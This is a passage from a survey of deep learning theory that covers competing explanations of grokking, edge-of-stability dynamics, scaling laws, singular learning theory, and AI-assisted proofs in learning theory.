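| Limits of the softmax | Training scales up the logits, and rounding may then stop it | Changing the softmax or the gradient produced grokking or removed the delay | Delays with other losses |

### Experiments that separate the explanations

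Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using squared error and no weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. The networks with the modified softmax also grokked while their weights grew, so neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is necessary for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists further counterexamples. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself similarly favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

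Softmax collapse also cannot be the general cause of grokking, because grokking occurs with squared error, where there is no softmax and larger logits soon overshoot their targets. With cross-entropy, the numerical account explains why a network may never leave the lazy phase without weight decay, which the lazy-to-rich account does not. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the squared-error settings too, and rounding in the softmax cannot explain that. Only the circuit theory predicted ungrokking, since a move from lazy to rich training does not imply that a network will discard good features when its training set shrinks.

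Weight decay can still set the length of the delay, as linear regression shows. When a model has more features than examples, part of its starting weights lies in directions that the training inputs don't cover. This part affects predictions for new inputs but not the training error, so only weight decay shrinks it. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it takes 10,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its starting size, and the model may have fitted its training data long before then.

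Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a timescale of $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ for weak weight decay, where $\beta$ is the momentum, the share of each step carried over from the last. A momentum of 0.9 would shorten the 10,000 steps to 1,000. The delays Kim measured in modular addition followed the formula. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that a similar delay occurs in ridge regression. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, in another model, delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already seen grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

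Late generalisation therefore has several sufficient causes, and their importance depends on the setting. Manir and Rupa (2026) compared architectures under matched conditions in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* and found that weight decay had the most influence on whether and when networks grokked. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a recent survey in which support for the explanations varied across tasks and architectures.

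Some of the evidence is also fragile. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeated experiments on a 12,000-parameter network with different random seeds and found that three striking conclusions from single runs were due to the particular seed used.

### How large a model must be to grok

None of these accounts predicts which models will grok. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tried to predict this for small transformers learning division modulo a prime $p$. They first measured capacity on random labels and found that their transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues had measured 3.6 bits per parameter in different models, which had to memorise whole strings.

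For $p=113$, half the division table has 6,328 entries. Storing each answer as if it were random takes 6.85 bits, or about 43,000 bits in all, so a model should need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Models well above that size often generalised with no delay, although one might expect grokking to start once a model is large enough to memorise the answers. These models learned the general rule before they had memorised the answers.

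Song and Ye therefore compared two training times. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a model needs to fit random labels with the same information content as the division data. The generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. Small models generalised faster than they memorised. As models grew, memorisation time fell more steeply than generalisation time, and grokking should begin at the model size where the two are equal.

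Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed starting size. But it was about 48% too high, so it predicts the trend much better than the actual size. The test is also not fully independent, because only the memorisation time comes from other data, while the generalisation time comes from training on the same task whose delay is being predicted.

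They took a greater risk by extrapolating. They fitted formulas to both times:

$$T_{\text{gen}}\propto p^{-0.452}P^{-1.11},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}\propto e^{15.5f},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $f$ is the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. Raising $f$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes memorisation take 4.7 times as long. In very large models $f$ is almost zero, so memorisation hardly gets any faster while generalisation still does, and the curves cross again. Between the two crossings lies the range of sizes that should grok. The formulas imply that this range narrows as $p$ grows and vanishes at about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

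The range did narrow in new experiments. No model at $p=193$, 197 or 199 grokked in all ten runs, but five cases with $p$ between 173 and 191 did. The prediction was therefore roughly right on unseen datasets. However, the formulas are still fitted curves, and Song and Ye's simplified theories do not reproduce how generalisation time depends on $p$ and $P$.

### Grokking in language models

Large language models mostly see each piece of text once or a few times. If every example is new, the training loss also measures performance on unseen data, so it can't fall long before the test loss. Kumar and colleagues make this point about unlimited data, and Power and colleagues had already seen the gap between the two falls close as their training sets grew. Grokking in its original form is therefore unlikely in large-scale training, and nobody has found it there.

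Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a weaker form of grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported "local grokking", in which the loss on one group of training texts levelled off and accuracy on a matching group of test questions jumped later. They found no single moment when the model, having memorised most of its data, began to generalise.

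The grouping weakens this result. They sorted the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group was bound to improve sharply around that checkpoint. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the study had no validation split and that the checkpoints were fine-tuned before testing, which makes it unclear how much of the effect came from pretraining.

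Muckatira and colleagues ran a cleaner test on grammar, training models with 35 to 130 million parameters and checking whether each preferred a correct sentence to a slightly altered, incorrect version. They compared sentence pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose phrase had not. For five of six grammatical rules, the main model reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first, and random divisions of the same sizes did not explain the difference. The sixth rule showed no lag. A lag within the first 2,000 steps fits the idea that memorised phrases help before general rules do, but it does not include the long stretch of perfect training accuracy that made grokking a puzzle.

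### The stability limit on a quadratic

The edge of stability needs no special dataset. The puzzle begins with the simplest possible loss, $L=\frac12cx^2$, where $c$ is the curvature and $x$ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is $cx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,cx=(1-\eta c)\,x .$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta c$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $c<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100:

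| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | practically 0 |
| 95 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 105 | −1.1 | 117 |

A negative factor means that each step crosses the minimum. If the curvature is above the limit of $2/\eta$, each step lands further from the minimum than the last. With many weights, the same calculation applies in every direction of curvature, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, reaches the limit first. According to classical theory, the learning rate should therefore be small enough to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$ throughout training.

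In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the whole dataset at every step. They found that the sharpness rose until it crossed the limit of $2/\eta$, and training became unstable. The loss then rose and fell from step to step but kept decreasing over the long run, while the sharpness stayed close to the limit. When they reduced the learning rate partway through, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it neared the new limit. Halving a learning rate of 0.02, for example, would raise the limit from 100 to 200.

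The quadratic can't explain this because its curvature never changes, so training that is unstable stays unstable. Stability alone also doesn't explain why training ends so near the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that training often ends well below it in several simpler problems. They constructed a function for which they proved that the final sharpness is just under $2/\eta$.

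### Why the sharpness stops rising

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, attribute the behaviour to a negative feedback loop, in which the instability itself lowers the sharpness. A loss with two variables shows the mechanism:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-a\,y .$$

Here $y$ is the curvature in the direction of $x$, and the term $-ay$ means that training can reduce the loss by moving to places with higher curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

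$$x\leftarrow(1-\eta y)\,x,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta\big(a-\tfrac12x^2\big).$$

With $\eta=0.02$ and $a=50$, $y$ rises by 1 per step while $x$ is close to zero. Once $y$ passes 100, $x$ starts to swing between positive and negative values, and the swings grow. At $x=\pm10$ the two effects on $y$ balance, and at $x=\pm20$ $y$ falls by 3 per step. When $y$ drops below 100, the swings shrink and $y$ starts to rise again. The positive and negative swings cancel in $x$ but not in $x^2$, so the oscillation can have a lasting effect on the curvature.

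If the swings matter only through their average size, one can leave them out and describe the smoother path underneath. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for this path, which they call the central flow. When one direction is unstable, it has the form

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\Big],$$

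where $t$ counts steps, $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Nobody has to fit $\sigma^2$ to the data, because only one value keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$. In the two-variable example it is $2a=100$, the square of the balancing value $x=\pm10$.

The equation does more than explain the number $2/\eta$. It predicts where the weights go over a long stretch of training, and it could have been wrong at any point. Cohen, Damian and colleagues report that it accurately predicted long-term trajectories of real networks. It is less accurate at very large learning rates, and less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. It may also fail for networks with abrupt changes of slope, such as those that set negative values to zero. The amount of computation it needs has limited the tests to small networks and datasets.

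Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops at the limit, but not why it rises that far in real networks. The example does not explain the rise either, because its term $-ay$ assumes that training moves towards higher curvature. The central flow describes training on the full dataset, whereas engineers normally use small random batches, whose noise also moves the weights. Theorists are still working on the dynamics, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

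Even so, work on the edge of stability has led to a more unified theory than work on grokking has. The stability limit came from a calculation that applies to any smooth loss, so theorists knew from the start which quantity to measure and what value to expect. Grokking had no such quantity. Each group studied a setting it could control, and the causes it found often applied only partly to other settings. Work on grokking did produce precise interventions and a detailed picture of one algorithm forming inside a network.

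### Scaling laws, a regularity without derived exponents

Neural scaling laws are more reliable than grokking and matter more in practice, but theory explains them less well than the edge of stability. As models, datasets and computation grow, the test loss of language models falls along a smooth curve, roughly

$$L(N)=L_\infty+A\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is, for example, the number of parameters and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. If $\alpha=0.1$, ten times as many parameters reduce the rest of the loss by 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many. Developers fit the curve to small models and use it to plan large ones.

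Theorists can derive such exponents for simple models, but not yet across realistic settings. For kernels, the exponent follows from the eigenvalues and the target function, but Vyas and colleagues found that real networks have larger exponents. Eric Michaud and others, whose proposal Varma and colleagues compare with their own, suggest that a model learns many separate skills and that larger models learn more of them. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and a model learns the $n$ most common ones. The skills it lacks then contribute a loss proportional to about $n^{-\alpha}$, which is a scaling law. But this calculation can give any exponent, depending on the assumed frequencies. Predicting the exponent for real text would first require identifying the skills and counting how often the text requires them.

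## Is it better to start from puzzles or from first principles?

Theorists studying the edge of stability had a surprising observation and an old calculation that showed them what to measure. Usually theorists have only one of the two, so they have to choose whether to start from a puzzle or from first principles. They disagree about which leads further.

### What a puzzle offers a theorist

Jeffares and van der Schaar give several reasons to study puzzles. The experiments need little computing power, and standard textbooks cover most of the background. Researchers aren't competing for the highest score on a benchmark, so a negative result can be as interesting as a positive one. The settings are also simple enough for mathematical analysis. Others had already called for more experimental research in the field. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini,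 2019) argued for hypothesis-driven research. *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* (Nakkiran and Belkin, 2022) proposed ways to give such work more recognition.

Experiments that take little compute are easy for other people to check. Two outside researchers repeated Anthropic's study of superposition, and one got very different numbers. But such experiments are also easy to run once and overinterpret, as Ootani found when three striking conclusions about grokking turned out to depend on the random seed.

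Puzzles have been most successful at refuting general beliefs, because one counterexample is enough, however artificial. Training a network to fit random labels has no practical use, but the experiment ruled out a whole family of explanations for generalisation. It didn't supply a replacement, and ten years later theorists are still looking for one.

A puzzle also gives theorists a result to test their theories against, and the more exact the observation, the more useful the test. Few theories would produce the number $2/\eta$ by accident, but several different mechanisms produce late generalisation.

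### Explaining puzzles by counting primes

Jeffares and van der Schaar object to treating puzzles as problems to solve one at a time, because an explanation that applies only to one effect has little value if that effect doesn't matter in practice. They are concerned with what they call edge cases, such as double descent, grokking and lottery tickets, which challenge intuition but rarely appear in practical work. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these three had 7,272 citations in total, and 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, a leading conference, mentioned at least one by name.

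Their theory that prime-valued parameters explain double descent and grokking is a parody of such explanations. The number of primes follows test performance, but it is mostly a stand-in for the size of the weights. Small weights round to 0 or 1, and neither is prime. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, when test accuracy also rises, so more of them round to 2, 3 or 5. In double descent, larger networks also have more weights to count. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that even weight size would be a useful explanation.

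The good fit is no evidence for the theory, because they already knew the curves when they chose what to count. An intervention would refute it. In a network whose units set negative values to zero, multiplying all the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the number of primes but keeps the output the same for every input.

Several explanations of grokking have passed intervention tests. They may still be narrow, but they are far better supported than the parody's prime-number theory. The parody conflates explanations that lack support with ones that are true but of little wider interest.

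Jeffares and van der Schaar take their idea of a narrow explanation from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticised ad hoc hypotheses. People add these to a theory to make it fit a new observation, and they have no other testable consequences. A broad explanation uses the puzzle to revise a theory about learning in general. For example, double descent led to a revision of the belief that engineers should stop enlarging a model once its performance starts to get worse.

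They accept that explanations lie on a spectrum and that deciding where each one falls takes judgement. Their own study with Curth lies towards the broad end. It began with double descent and produced a measure of complexity that applies to decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

### Can researchers tell in advance what will be useful?

Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers first catalogue the conditions in which a puzzle appears, and share code so that others don't have to rebuild the experiment. They also advise researchers to consider early on how an explanation might be used, to compare it with its rivals, and to adopt habits from other sciences, such as registering predictions before an experiment and reporting negative results. Work on grokking shows why comparison matters, because groups proposed explanations in different settings and the matched comparison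 by Manir and Rupa didn't come out until four years after the original paper.

They consider three objections. One is that curiosity is reason enough to do research. They reply that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. That doesn't show that research chosen for its usefulness turns out to be more useful. Another objection is that many researchers already think this way. They partly agree, but say that published papers often don't reflect it, and admit that this judgement is subjective.

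The third objection is that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They answer that funding bodies and researchers make such forecasts all the time, and that a noisy estimate is better than a random choice. The cases in deep learning are less encouraging. Someone ranking projects by expected usefulness in 2018 might well have put lottery tickets first, because they seemed likely to reduce the compute needed for training. They have not done so, although ideas from that work proved useful elsewhere. The clearest practical success of recent theory, the μP rule for carrying learning rates over to larger models, came from abstract work on infinitely wide networks.

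They also exclude puzzles that matter in practice, such as catastrophic forgetting and the memorisation of training data, from their argument. They say even a narrow explanation of these can be valuable. If someone can explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, developers can use the answer even if it applies to nothing else.

### The programme for a mechanics of learning

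Simon and colleagues make the most detailed case for a general theory, though they are advocates for their own field. The 14 authors include Arthur Jacot, who derived the neural tangent kernel, and Jeremy Cohen, who measured the edge of stability. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would predict averages and totals without following every weight, much as the physics of gases does without following every particle. It would also aim to predict typical behaviour accurately, whereas the older bounds on generalisation gave guarantees for the worst case.

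They list seven requirements for such a theory. Existing work meets some of them and misses others:

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | It follows from the equations of training | Missed by scaling laws, whose exponents nobody can yet derive across realistic settings |
| Mathematical | It makes exact, quantitative statements | Missed by the claim that training prefers simple functions, unless someone defines "simple" |
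| Predictive | Repeatable measurements can confirm or refute it | Met by the formula that predicted individual images from convolutional diffusion models |
| Comprehensive | It covers training, internal features and final weights together | Missed by the fixed kernel, which assumes that features barely change |
| Intuitive | It offers simple insight | Met by the stability limit, which follows from a one-variable quadratic |
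| Useful | It helps engineers | Met by μP |
| Humble | It is explicit about where it fails | Met by the central flow, with its stated limits on learning rates and architectures |

They point to five kinds of work as evidence that the theory is coming. Theorists can exactly solve simplified models such as deep linear networks, and they can simplify large networks by treating them as infinite. Experimenters have found simple laws, such as scaling laws. Theorists can work out the effect of some training settings separately from the rest of training, as they did for width and the learning rate in μP. Finally, some behaviours recur across very different systems.

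In one experiment of this last kind, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. An explanation can't depend on the details of one architecture. The evidence for similar internal representations is weaker, because the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

The first two kinds of work are bottom-up and the third is top-down. Simon and colleagues think both belong in the theory, but they warn that most overall statistics of a network follow no simple law, so theorists have to search for those that do.

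One regularity of deep linear networks first looked like a curiosity and later turned out to follow from a general principle. Its simplest case is a network with two weights in a row, whose output is $abx$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-g\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-g\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(a^2-b^2\big)=-2g\,ab+2g\,ab=0 .$$

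The difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes during training. Suppose training starts at $a=3$ and $b=0$ and the correct product is 20. Infinitely many pairs have this product, including 20 and 1, but training ends at 5 and 4 because $5^2-4^2=3^2-0^2=9$. Theorists traced this law to a symmetry, which is that doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged, just as multiplying and dividing by ten did in the test of the prime-number theory. Networks with nonlinear units have related symmetries, so they have similar conserved quantities. The randomness of ordinary training disturbs these quantities only slightly and in predictable ways.

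Whether the two approaches correct each other matters more than which one researchers start from. Experiments in which the fixed kernel failed led theorists towards the limit behind μP, and the theory of lazy and rich training helped explain conflicting experimental results on forgetting. Explanations focused on a single puzzle, such as the numerical account of grokking, have explained less about other settings.

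### Effective theory

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a book by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, starts from an infinitely wide network and adds corrections for finite width. Physicists call this kind of approximation an effective theory. A fully connected network with random starting weights shows which quantity sets the size of the corrections. Let each of the $L$ layers have $n$ units that set negative values to zero, and choose the variance of the weights so that signals keep the same average strength from layer to layer. Each layer still multiplies the strength by a random factor, which has an average of 1 and a variance of $5/n$. After $L$ layers, the variances add up to about

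$$\frac{5L}{n}.$$

With 10 layers of 500 units, this is 0.1, so the strength typically varies by about 30% from one random start to another. With 100 layers, it would be too large to treat as a small correction. The theory therefore predicts that departures from the infinite-width limit depend on the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is very small, the network barely learns features, and when it is too large, random fluctuations dominate, so the best ratio should lie in between. The book also derives how residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make greater depth possible. But it treats feature learning as an effect of finite width, whereas in the limit behind μP, an infinitely wide network can learn features too.

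### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and gives more to those that explain the data well. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents this Bayesian account as an idealisation whose predictions researchers have to test on networks trained by SGD.

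Its central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Around a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. For the loss $w^2$, these weights lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. For $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda=\frac14$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. For a Bayesian learner with a large number $n$ of examples, the expected error above the best possible is about $\lambda/n$. A network with a billion weights can therefore get close to the best possible error if its learning coefficient is small.

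The theory also predicts sudden changes. With $n$ examples, Bayesian learning favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy,

$$F\approx n\,L+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss at the region's best point. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda=5$, and a complicated one has $\lambda=15$ but an average loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple one wins as long as $0.01\,n$ is less than $10\ln n$, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, probability moves quickly to the complicated solution.

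Tests of the theory have given mixed results. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives learning coefficients for small networks with quadratic units, and reports that measured values tracked the start of generalisation and were related to how severe grokking was. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, recovered some known scaling laws in toy models, but other results did not match the theory. The coefficient is also hard to calculate. Theorists have formulas for deep linear networks, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for three-layer nonlinear networks.

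Practical work has moved towards studying the insides of networks. Hoogland describes measuring how a language model's loss responds when researchers change the data slightly and disturb one part of the model. These measurements separated the attention heads that continue repeated patterns from other heads. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to connect training data with the structures a network learns. Hoogland hopes developers will eventually be able to choose data that produce a desired structure.

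The theory's main weakness is still the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. In the comments on the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a defender said the theory shows why very large models don't have to generalise poorly, but doesn't explain why networks trained by SGD generalise well. A critic doubted that the formula for free energy is accurate when a network has far more weights than examples, because the terms it leaves out may then be larger than those it keeps. The defender replied that the theory can work well with modest amounts of data and that the question has to be tested by experiment.

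### Slow progress and incompatible assumptions

In *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, Telgarsky (2024) calls progress in the field "glacial" and uses his own results as examples. In 2016 he proved that some deep networks compute functions that much shallower networks can't approximate unless they are exponentially larger. Eight years later, nobody had shown the same for networks that differ by only one layer, or found practical examples. In 2017 he helped prove a bound based on spectral norms and margins, of the kind that Nagarajan and Kolter later criticised. The bound is still loose, and it assumes independent examples from a single source, which doesn't suit language models.

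He also complains that theorists make inconsistent assumptions and play them down. One theorem may require infinite width and another a particular kind of data, so nobody can combine them. He contrasts this with computer science, where thousands of results can share the unproven assumption that $\mathrm{P}\ne\mathrm{NP}$. Deep learning might benefit from a similar conjecture that theorists could build on before anyone proves it. One example is that, under stated conditions on the architecture and data, gradient descent passes through a solution with certain useful properties. Explanations of grokking support his complaint, since they make different assumptions about the loss function and weight decay, which makes them hard to combine.

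Telgarsky thinks theorists should experiment more, and describes an experiment as a kind of theorem about one architecture and one algorithm. But he doubts that the same work will often have both beautiful mathematics and practical consequences, with μP as an exception.

In 2026, Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the modular addition study by Nanda and colleagues, reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues. He thought they had made a better case that some theory would emerge than that it would be broad or useful. In his view, the field had mostly reproduced known effects. He accepted μP as an exception, but noted that one can derive it from a toy model. He also pointed out that researchers in learning mechanics don't try to find out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

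Days later he partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then read that it built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals grow or shrink as they pass through a random network, the question behind the $5L/n$ calculation. He concluded that at least one line of theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. But he still saw no established theory of why overparameterised networks generalise or which features they learn, and he thought that work on infinite width didn't address the problem raised by random labels.

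### Does a theory of data have to come first?

Some critics think that theorists are studying the wrong half of the problem. Their argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, which says that no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible data. Suppose each of ten inputs has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen nine of them with their labels. Only two ways of labelling all ten inputs agree with the nine known labels, one with a 0 for the last input and one with a 1. Any prediction is therefore right in half of the cases. A learner can do better only if real data have structure that makes one label more likely than the other.

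Hoogland adds that, in practice, training the same architecture on different data gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar internal representations. This suggests that the data matter more than the architecture, at least among architectures that work well.

Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The theory of learning is necessary because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners as well. A program that always answers 0 won't learn from any data, however orderly. The more successful theories of the puzzles also combine the two. Predicting a kernel's test error requires its eigenvalues on the actual inputs, overfitting in linear regression is benign only for certain patterns of variance in the inputs, and Feldman's case for memorisation depends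 on how many rare kinds of example the data contains.

These theories need only a few facts about the data, so theorists may not need a complete description of language or photographs. Simon and colleagues call the search for a small set of sufficient statistics one of the field's main open problems. They cite a 2026 study, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, as a step towards predicting scaling exponents this way.

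### Theorems found with AI

Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own, and expected breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. They also argued that people will need a theory they can understand themselves in order to oversee AI systems.

AI had already produced new learning theory by then. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) took up an open question from 2019 about whether more data always helps on average when a model's assumptions are right and it is fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. More data can fail to help when the assumptions are wrong, and it fails to help at the peak of double descent.

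In the simplest case, a learner estimates the variance of a bell curve whose mean is known to be zero. With one or two measurements, the expected loss from using the estimate is infinite, because the estimate can be so close to zero that the model assigns almost no probability to the values that occur. The expected loss is 0.82 with three measurements, 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five. Sellke and Yin prove that it keeps falling, and that each new measurement helps less than the one before. The result extends to bell curves in many dimensions and to linear regression with normally distributed inputs and errors. It is consistent with double descent, because the expected loss is finite only when there are more examples than features, and on that side of the peak more data helps.

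Versions of GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs. Sellke and Yin asked simple follow-up questions, such as what happens in higher dimensions, but suggested no strategies. They then checked the proofs and edited the text. They found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that didn't affect the rest. An unreleased version of the model also proved the stronger result about diminishing returns without being asked.

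AI played a smaller part in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026). One of the authors found the first proof, and language models then helped make it much shorter. In the authors' informal, single-attempt test in June 2026, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof from the theorem statement alone.

In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, settled a basic question about depth, partly with the help of AI. A ReLU network, whose units set negative values to zero, can find the larger of two numbers with one hidden layer, because

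$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1).$$

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can find the largest of four numbers by comparing them in pairs and then comparing the larger number from each pair. This method takes ten hidden layers for 1,000 numbers, and theorists had conjectured that no network could find the largest with fewer. Some of the same researchers had already disproved the conjecture. The new theorem shows that two hidden layers are enough for this task and for every other function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute.

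The theorem puts no limit on width, so it is compatible with Telgarsky's 2016 result that a shallow network may need exponentially more units. Depth must therefore help by reducing the number of units or making training easier, not by letting networks compute functions that networks with two hidden layers can't.

In all three cases, people had stated the question before AI helped to answer it. If proofs become easy to produce, precise questions become more valuable, and puzzles are one source of them. Telgarsky made a related suggestion in 2024, by analogy with chess. Chess programs play far better than people and can't explain their moves, but players still learn from the scores programs give to positions. A system that could quickly assess whether a conjecture is true might similarly help theorists, even if they couldn't follow its proofs.
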